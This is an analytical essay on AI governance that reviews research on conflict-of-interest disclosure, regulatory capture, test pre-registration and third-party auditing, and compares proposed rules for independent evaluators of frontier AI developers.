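Cain's dissertation, also titled *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, describes the experiment, in which 147 students played either advisers or estimators. Advisers examined six jars of coins closely and knew that each held between $10 and $30. Estimators saw each jar for about ten seconds from three feet away, read an adviser's suggestion and guessed the value. Estimators earned more for accurate guesses. Some advisers also earned more when the estimator was accurate, while others earned more when the estimator guessed too high. The jars held $18.16 on average.

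| | Adviser gains from accuracy | Adviser gains from high guesses, undisclosed | Adviser gains from high guesses, disclosed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average advice | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Average guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Average size of error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's pay per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

Disclosure raised the advice by $4. The gap between the advice and the guess widened by only about $2.50, which was not statistically significant. So estimators may have become more suspicious, but not enough to cancel the extra exaggeration.

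The average guess with disclosure was almost exactly right, but this was partly luck. The students tended to undervalue the jars, so inflated advice pushed them towards the truth. Even so, individual guesses were further off with disclosure than without it, and estimators earned less.

A second experiment avoided this problem by using the sale prices of real houses, which averaged about $190,000. Advisers who gained from high guesses suggested about $236,000 on average without disclosure and $255,000 with it. This time Cain found that disclosure led estimators to discount the advice significantly more, and in the right direction, but the overall effect on earnings was similar.

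Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011), in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, studied two reasons why advisers exaggerate more after disclosing a conflict of interest. Advisers may inflate their advice because they expect listeners to discount it, or they may feel less guilty about exaggerating because the listener has been warned. Listeners also find it hard to disregard a number once they have seen it. In an unpublished experiment that Cain describes, 112 students answered questions such as how many people live in the United States after seeing a figure 50% too high or too low. Telling them that the figure's source wanted a high or low answer made no significant difference.

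The doctors' scepticism and the estimators' failure to discount enough are compatible. Kesselheim measured whether people react to a conflict of interest, while Cain and colleagues measured whether they react enough when the person with the conflict can respond. The doctors also had training that helped them judge a trial, whereas the estimators had only ten seconds to look at a jar. People can therefore be too suspicious of a well-run test and still trust an expert's estimate too much, even if the same company produced both.

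### When disclosure works better

Other researchers have found that disclosure can reduce bias. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, review experiments in which disclosure helped when advisers had reputations to protect, listeners could punish bad advice, or advisers worked under a norm of putting clients first. They object that these experiments made dishonesty unrealistically easy to identify. In one, advisers knew a narrow range that contained the true value, and feedback often showed when their advice fell outside it. A doctor with a conflict of interest, by contrast, can usually believe, or at least claim to believe, that the advice was sound.

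Cain was defending his own earlier result, but the distinction is useful. Disclosing a lab's interests could make it more careful when it reports its score on a public test, because someone can repeat the test and embarrass the company if the score is wrong. Disclosure is least likely to restrain the lab when its staff conclude that a model has not dramatically accelerated their research, because nobody outside can show that they exaggerated.

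In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy repeated the coin-jar task with advisers who had reputations to consider. They concluded that mandatory disclosure can still make matters worse, and suggested that it may be unnecessary where advisers compete for clients.

Unlike these advisers, labs usually have interests that are already public. Anthropic announced its donations, so an official can't compare its reports before and after a disclosure. Still, the experiments give reason to watch for stronger language from a lab that expects disbelief, whether it is warning about a danger or playing one down.

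### Information that only the industry has

An official who distrusts a company may still need its help. In *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (2010), the law professor Wendy Wagner defines "information capture" as using excessive information, and the effort needed to deal with it, to gain control over a rule. This can happen even when officials are determined to resist industry or when companies have no plan to manipulate anyone.

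American law requires agencies to consider the comments they receive but doesn't limit how much anyone may submit. A company can send technical memos, request meetings and threaten to sue over details the agency has missed. Public interest groups need time and money to respond to each new document, and some give up. The agency then hears mostly from one side, and the easiest way to write a rule that will survive in court is to work closely with the companies that know the technology and might sue.

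Wagner gives early figures from a study of rules on hazardous air pollutants. Before proposing a rule, the Environmental Protection Agency recorded an average of 153 contacts with industry, 9 with state and local regulators and 0.7 with public interest groups. Industry also sent more than 76% of the later comments. These figures measure access rather than influence, and they may miss some contacts because agencies don't have to record all of them before proposing a rule.

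A regulator of frontier AI could have the same problem without being overwhelmed by documents, because only the lab can run its unreleased models or search its internal transcripts. An official may doubt a lab's conclusion because of its motives and still have no other figures to use.

### Charities that comment after a corporate gift

Officials often look for agreement from groups with different interests. Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues (2021) examined in *Hall of Mirrors* whether corporate gifts to non-profits make that agreement less informative. They matched grants from the foundations of large American companies with comments on proposed federal rules from 2003 to 2016. The sample included 892 companies and 11,002 non-profits that had received grants.

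A non-profit was 76% more likely to comment on the same rule as a company when that company had donated to it in the preceding year. The comparison accounted for how much each company and non-profit generally tended to be active on the same subjects. Their comments were also most alike in the year after a donation.

Bertrand and colleagues found that agencies' final explanations were closer to a company's comment when one of its recent grantees had also commented, a modest difference of about 16% of a standard deviation. Agencies that regularly name commenters mentioned such companies about 33% more often. Accounting for the company's lobbying spending barely changed the result. However, the researchers could not see every contact between a company and an agency, so these patterns don't prove that the grantee's comment changed the agency's mind.

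When a company donates to a group that files comments supporting it, the company may be buying the comments or funding a group that already agreed with it. Some donations look like payment for comments. In 2014, Florida Power and Light doubled its donations to the Florida conference of the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, while asking regulators to restrict rooftop solar power and weaken energy-efficiency goals. The conference filed comments that repeated the utility's lobbying material word for word, and the regulators cited those comments when ruling in the utility's favour.

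A company's funding of non-profits can mislead an official even when it doesn't change their opinions. Suppose ten non-profits have opinions on a rule, five on each side, and a company pays for its five supporters to write detailed comments. An official who doesn't know about the money will overestimate the independent support for the company's side. Disclosure would help because the official would then know why those groups were able to comment.

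The study covers foundation grants to charities but not direct corporate gifts or executives' personal gifts, which are harder to trace. Much of the AI industry's political money takes those forms, including Anthropic's donations to Public First Action. An official who hears the same argument from Anthropic and from a group it funds should treat the group's support as partly dependent on Anthropic. The same applies to Leading the Future's donors and other groups they finance.

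### Who brings evidence on AI rules

In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) found that AI companies supplied fewer technical sources in public comments than other commenters did. If information capture worked mainly through public comments, the companies should have supplied the most. The researchers collected 2,664 substantial comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI, and used language models to extract the sources each comment cited.

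Comments from governments, universities, civil society and trade associations contained 1.7 to 2.4 times as many citations as business comments of the same length. University comments cited about eight times as many research articles. Businesses mostly cited websites, which could include technical reports as well as blog posts.

Businesses cited themselves in about half of their comments, a rate not reliably different from that of other groups. Across all groups, 38 commenters, spanning several kinds of organisation, made 55% of the self-citations. When businesses cited their own research, 64% of it had not yet been peer reviewed, compared with 38.5% for universities.

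These results are evidence against a flood of industry citations, but not against information capture in general. A lab's unpublished test result could be the most important evidence in a comment without adding to the number of citations. Companies can also give officials information in private meetings, where Wagner thinks they have much of their influence. Tran and colleagues did not measure what regulators did with the evidence. They cite a study of 854 federal rules, which found that about two-thirds of the times agencies referred to comments, they did not change the binding text. This finding is also a reason not to treat the extra mentions in Bertrand's study as proof of influence.

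### An experiment on lobbying and belief

None of these studies isolates the effect of lobbying on whether people believe a lab's safety claims. An opinion poll about trust in AI companies could not isolate it either, because someone who distrusts a company may dislike its politics, its products or large companies in general. Election results could not isolate it because people vote for many reasons.

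An experiment could adapt Kesselheim's design. Officials and members of the public would read a short safety report from an invented developer, which would avoid existing opinions about Anthropic or OpenAI. The researchers would randomly vary three things:

- whether the report warns of a danger or says the risk is low;
- whether the developer funds support for AI rules, funds opposition to them, gives the same sum to an unrelated charity or gives nothing;
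- whether an outside evaluator has repeated the main test.

Each person would estimate the chance that the model is dangerous before and after reading. If readers see support for rules as a bid to burden competitors, that support should make them doubt the warning more than the reassurance. If they see it as a costly signal, it should make the warning more convincing. If they simply dislike political spending, they will discount every version, including the one an outsider has checked.

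The size of the reaction would matter as much as its direction. In the earlier numerical example, news of lobbying should have moved a reader's estimate by about one percentage point. If people's estimates typically vary by 25 points, an experiment would need about 400 people in each group to reliably detect a five-point difference, but nearly 10,000 to detect a one-point difference. Comparing each person's estimates before and after they read the news would reduce those numbers. Even so, a moderately sized experiment could detect an overreaction much more easily than it could confirm that readers had reacted by the right amount.

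A second experiment could test whether lobbying should change readers' beliefs at all. Some participants would play developers who know the results of a safety test, can pay to campaign for a rule and then write a report. Others would read the report and earn money for estimating the true risk accurately. The researchers could then see whether developers who campaigned exaggerated more than those who didn't, and whether readers who learned about the campaign made better estimates. The answer would depend partly on the profits and penalties the researchers chose, so they would need to try several combinations, including one in which the rule costs the developer who campaigned for it more than it brings in.

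## Arrangements that make a developer's report easier to believe

Readers correct poorly for a company's interests, so changing how the company produces its report may work better than relying on readers to adjust. A developer can mislead people by leaving out bad results, hiring a lenient evaluator, making false statements or hiding what it stands to gain. Other industries have tried remedies for most of these problems, but researchers have measured the effects of only a few of those remedies.

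### Registering tests in advance

A company that declares its tests before running them can't quietly drop the ones that go badly. The best-known evidence for this comes from heart research. In 2000 the US government opened ClinicalTrials.gov, a public website where researchers record their plans in advance, including the main outcome they will use to judge a treatment.

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the main outcome. Of the 25 published later, all of which had been registered, only 2 (8%) did.

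Twelve of the later trials found a significant benefit on some other heart-related outcome. If the researchers had been free to present that as their main finding, about half of the later trials would have looked successful, close to the earlier rate. But every trial after 2000 was registered and no earlier trial was, so the comparison can't separate the effect of registration from the effects of other changes around that time. For example, ordinary heart treatment had improved, which left less room for a new treatment to do better. Registration probably explains part of the fall, but nobody can say how much.

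No AI rule in force appears to require developers to declare their tests beforehand. The closest provision is in the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill that is not yet law, and it would bind evaluators rather than developers. An organisation seeking a licence to evaluate the largest developers would first have to give the Commerce Department a plan of its benchmarks, metrics and methods. It could lose the licence if it departed from the plan in a way that seriously impaired its work.

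Developers would have a weaker duty under the bill. They would publish a safety framework with their risk thresholds and, with each new model, report every assessment of catastrophic risk they had carried out under that framework. They would not have to report tests they ran outside the framework, and the bill does not require the framework to set the number of attempts. *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* (Germer, 2026) criticises the bill for not requiring contemporaneous records, which a company makes at the time of the events. Such records would help an evaluator find tests that a developer had left out.

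Registration is also easier to evade in AI than in medicine. A heart trial takes years and involves hundreds of doctors and patients, so a company can hardly run one in secret before registering it. An AI lab can run many tests of a model in an afternoon. If the model passed 12 of 20 private tests and the lab then registered only those 12, the lab could truthfully report that the model had passed every registered test. To prevent this, an outsider would need to choose some of the tests or have access to the lab's logs. Labs should still be free to report surprising results from unregistered tests, as long as they label them as unregistered.

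Anthropic's June 2026 framework would require a risk report to give a representative picture of what the developer knows, so that a reader of the public version would reach a similar conclusion to someone who had seen everything. That is a good standard, but only someone who has seen everything can tell whether a report meets it. Amodei accepts that Anthropic's own reports have this problem, saying "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*).

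### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on how to make outside evaluators more honest comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where certain factories must hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2013) describe an experiment with 473 of these factories in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. About half kept the existing system, in which each factory chose and paid its own auditor. For the rest, the researchers and the state regulator changed several things at once:

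- they assigned auditors to factories at random;
- they paid every auditor a fixed fee from a common pool;
- they sent other technicians to repeat some of the measurements;
- in the second year, they paid auditors more for accurate readings.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, but repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. The factories they audited also cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the worst polluters made most of the cuts. Gujarat's regulator later adopted random assignment more widely.

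An improvement of that size would matter a great deal for AI. In the earlier numerical example, an evaluator missed half of all high risks, so after a "low risk" verdict the reader still estimated a 6.8% chance that the risk was high. Cutting those misses by 80% would reduce that estimate to 1.4%.

The researchers introduced the changes together, so the experiment doesn't show which mattered most. The comparison with AI is also imperfect. A technician could remeasure a chimney to check the auditor's number, but two honest evaluators could study the same model and disagree about the risk of catastrophe. Repeat checks should therefore work better for individual test results than for an overall judgment. The factories also had a reason to respond, because the regulator could punish them for heavy pollution.

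### The rules proposed for AI evaluators

AI evaluation is still largely voluntary. IAPP's *A view from DC a bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI* identifies independent audits as the main feature that sets Illinois's SB 315 apart from the California and New York laws. Federal proposals differ on how evaluators would qualify and who would control them. The table compares the FRONTIER Act's rules for the largest developers with Anthropic's framework and the draft bill that leaked in October.

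| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's framework, June 2026 | Anthropic's draft bill, October 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Licence | Required, from the Commerce Department | An option for government to explore | None; evaluators register and certify themselves |
| Standards for evaluators | Commerce sets them | Recommended | Commerce has no power to set them |
| Who chooses | The developer | The developer, though officials could assign highly rated evaluators at random | The developer |
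| Who pays | The developer, subject to conflict-of-interest rules | Public money or a common fund suggested | The developer may pay if the fee does not depend on the result |
| Deadline for warning Commerce of imminent danger | 72 hours | None | 72 hours |

None of the proposals would require the whole Gujarat system. The FRONTIER Act comes closest on repeat checks, because the Commerce Department could order a new assessment at any time to reproduce or validate an earlier finding, but the developer would still choose its evaluator. Anthropic's framework mentions random assignment and a common fund only as possibilities.

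Anthropic's draft and the FRONTIER Act's rules for yearly audits both ban paying evaluators by result, but this still leaves an evaluator with a strong reason to please its client. Suppose an evaluator earns $5 million a year from a lab, and a harsh report would cut its chance of being rehired from 90% to 50%. The harsh report would cost it $2 million in expected income next year, even though the lab pays the full fee for this year's report. Assigning evaluators at random removes that pressure because the lab can't decide who gets the work.

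Anthropic's draft bill is clearly weaker on evaluators than the company's own framework. In the framework, Anthropic warned of "evaluator shopping", with companies seeking out whoever will ask the least of them, and suggested ratings and random assignment to prevent it. The draft omitted both, according to Hashim's and Stanciuc's accounts of its evaluator rules. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, whose reply Mowshowitz reproduces, said the draft did not include everything the company wanted. Anthropic had said only that officials "could" assign evaluators at random, so it did not break a firm promise. But it had recommended standards for evaluators without that qualification, and the draft omitted those too.

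The proposals also differ on what evaluators could see and publish. Under the FRONTIER Act, the largest developers would have to give evaluators unredacted records and access to staff and systems. Under Anthropic's framework, evaluators would get only the unredacted risk report and system cards, access to the most capable models, and reasonable answers to relevant questions. With access to records, an evaluator could look for a test that nobody had mentioned instead of having to know what to ask.

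Anthropic's framework has stronger publication rules than the FRONTIER Act. The evaluator would publish its own review, state whether it disagreed with the developer's main claims and judge whether the redactions were appropriate. It could generally publish anything except confidential information, including complaints about how the developer had behaved during the review. Under the FRONTIER Act, the evaluator would send its report to Commerce and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not soften it before officials saw it. But the developer would publish the redacted version. Officials who thought the developer had removed too much could ask Commerce to review the redactions.

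The FRONTIER Act's strictest rules would also cover few companies. They would apply only to those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). Companies with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over the same period would need only a yearly audit of whether they had followed their own frameworks. The Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for those frameworks, but a company could pass the audit by following a framework that barely met them.

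Anthropic has already gone beyond its own framework by giving outside evaluators permanent access to the company, a change Amodei announced in September (Nolan, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, 2026). *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists embedded evaluators among the principles for legislation that Amodei proposed in November. A company can withdraw voluntary access, perhaps just when an evaluator is about to find something serious, so a legal right to access would make the resulting reports more convincing.

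### Liability for false statements

Evaluators can't check everything, so the penalties for lying also matter. The heaviest may come from securities law, which protects investors. Once a company's registration statement takes effect and it sells shares, buyers can sue if the document misstated an important fact or was misleading because of an omission. They generally don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. If a company sold $20 billion of shares and the price fell by a tenth when the truth came out, the claims could reach $2 billion, minus any part of the fall the company could show had other causes.

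Securities law mainly covers what matters to investors. A lab that understated a danger to the public might escape liability if the danger had little effect on its share price. Investors also rarely sue a company for overstating its risks, so the law gives a lab more reason to be careful with reassurances than with warnings. It applies more weakly to a system card than to a prospectus, because investors who sue over statements outside a prospectus usually have to show that the company deceived them knowingly or recklessly.

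State AI laws cover safety statements directly, but their penalties are small. California's SB 53 allows up to $1 million per violation, about eight minutes of Anthropic's recent sales. New York's RAISE Act allows $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, down from $10 million and $30 million in the version legislators first passed. The FRONTIER Act would allow up to $1 million for each day a violation continued, so a year-long violation could cost $365 million, or about two days of Anthropic's sales. A lab might worry more about the damage to its reputation.

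All these rules work better against false factual claims than against optimistic judgments. If a developer reports that its monitor caught 95 of 100 harmful actions when the log shows 80, a court can compare the two numbers. If it reports that overall risk is low, a court would have to decide what "low" means and whether a reasonable company could have believed it. METR criticised Anthropic's evidence but still agreed that the risk was probably low, so a court could hardly call Anthropic's conclusion a lie.

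In *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015), a company had said in a registration statement that it believed its contracts were legal. The US Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion is not a false statement of fact just because it turns out to be wrong, but that it can mislead investors if the company leaves out important facts about how it formed that opinion. For example, a company that declares its conduct lawful without consulting a lawyer may have misled people who assumed it had. A lab that called a risk low without running the obvious test could face the same objection.

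SB 53 excuses a developer's statements if they were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. The FRONTIER Act has a similar exception, but it would also forbid a developer from knowingly conveying "a false impression" in its report on a new model. That ban might cover a developer that deliberately published only its best results, even if each one was accurate. Proving a violation would require evidence of what the developer knew.

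### Protection for employees

That evidence is often inside the company, and employees may be the only people who can reveal it. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales, 2010) examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Employees exposed 17% of the cases that outsiders or staff brought to light, more than either auditors or the securities regulator. In 82% of the cases with a named employee, the employee reported being fired, resigning under pressure or losing important responsibilities. These figures cover only frauds that came out, so they leave out employees who stayed silent.

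SB 53 prohibits retaliation against employees who work on the most serious risks and report a substantial danger or a violation of the law. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. Anthropic's framework would extend protection to contractors and ban agreements that stop people from reporting. The company's draft bill would leave whistleblower protection to the states, according to its head of federal affairs. The summary of the FRONTIER Act lists no section on whistleblowers. The act would let members of the public report serious incidents to the Commerce Department confidentially. An employee could presumably use that channel, but confidentiality may not help much if only a few people knew about the incident.

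Registration would make whistleblowing and liability more effective. An employee who thinks a risk assessment is too optimistic can report only an opinion, but if the company registered a plan to run a test 100 times and stopped after 20 encouraging runs, the employee can report a fact that officials can check.

### Disclosing lobbying in the report itself

A lab's safety report could also include a statement of its political interests. It might list the bills the company lobbied on in the past year, its position on each, its donations to political groups and any large ones by its senior executives. Medical journals ask authors for comparable statements about money from drug companies. None of the AI laws and proposals compared here would require this. Evaluators would have to disclose their funding under the FRONTIER Act, and large developers would have to register their main owners, but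 neither would have to describe their political spending.

A statement disclosing political spending would probably help only a little. Anthropic's donations are already public, and news of lobbying changed the estimate in the earlier example by only about one percentage point. The coin-jar experiments also suggest that disclosure can lead an adviser to exaggerate more. A statement would be most useful for money that is otherwise hard to trace, such as gifts to non-profits that don't name their donors.

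The rule would also miss many people it should cover. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz fund opposition to AI rules but do not publish system cards, so they would have nothing to attach a statement to. A rule for everyone who submits evidence on an AI bill or regulation would cover investors, trade associations and the groups they fund as well as the labs, though in the United States it might face a free speech challenge. The statement should come with the original test results, because a reader who sees only the donations has reason to doubt the safety claims but no way to check them.

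### Cost, secrecy and the supply of evaluators

Developers can easily afford more outside checks. Twenty full-time evaluators at $500,000 each would cost $10 million a year, less than two hours of Anthropic's recent sales. Having to wait for an evaluator before releasing a model would cost a lab more. Giving evaluators permanent access should shorten the wait, because they could start work while the lab was still training the model.

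A more serious objection is that each person with access to a lab's most capable models and unredacted records is another person a spy could target, and some of those records describe ways to get around the safeguards. The FRONTIER Act would let developers impose narrowly tailored security measures, and evaluators would have to describe any important limit on their access. Anthropic's framework would require evaluators themselves to protect sensitive models, which small non-profits may find expensive.

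There are also too few evaluators. Random assignment achieves little when an official has only two or three organisations to choose from. The FRONTIER Act allows for this shortage by requiring the largest developers to hire a licensed evaluator only after Commerce has licensed one with room for a client. They would then have up to a year to do so. If nobody qualified, the requirement would never take effect. Anthropic suggests that a government agency could eventually do the evaluations itself. This would ease the shortage, but the evaluations would depend on the agency's budget and political independence.

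Stricter independence rules would worsen the shortage of qualified evaluators. Many of the people who understand frontier models have worked at a lab, own shares in one or have friends there. Excluding them all would leave evaluators who knew less and relied more on the developer's explanations. Anthropic's framework suggests a waiting period before people move between evaluators and labs, and the FRONTIER Act would have Congress's audit office report every year on how independent the evaluators were. Embedded evaluators need particular attention, since someone who works beside a lab's staff for years may come to share their view of what is normal.

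The threat of losing a licence can discipline an evaluator, but licensing also gives officials power over evaluators. Under the FRONTIER Act, Commerce could revoke the licence of an evaluator that had approved a model without adequate safeguards. Safeguards are adequate if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, which people could easily disagree about. An administration friendly to the labs could license lenient evaluators, and one hostile to a particular lab could pressure evaluators that had reported favourably on that lab. The bill would also protect licensed evaluators from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe. Few organisations would accept the work if one mistake could bankrupt them, but the protection makes loss of the licence the main penalty for careless work.
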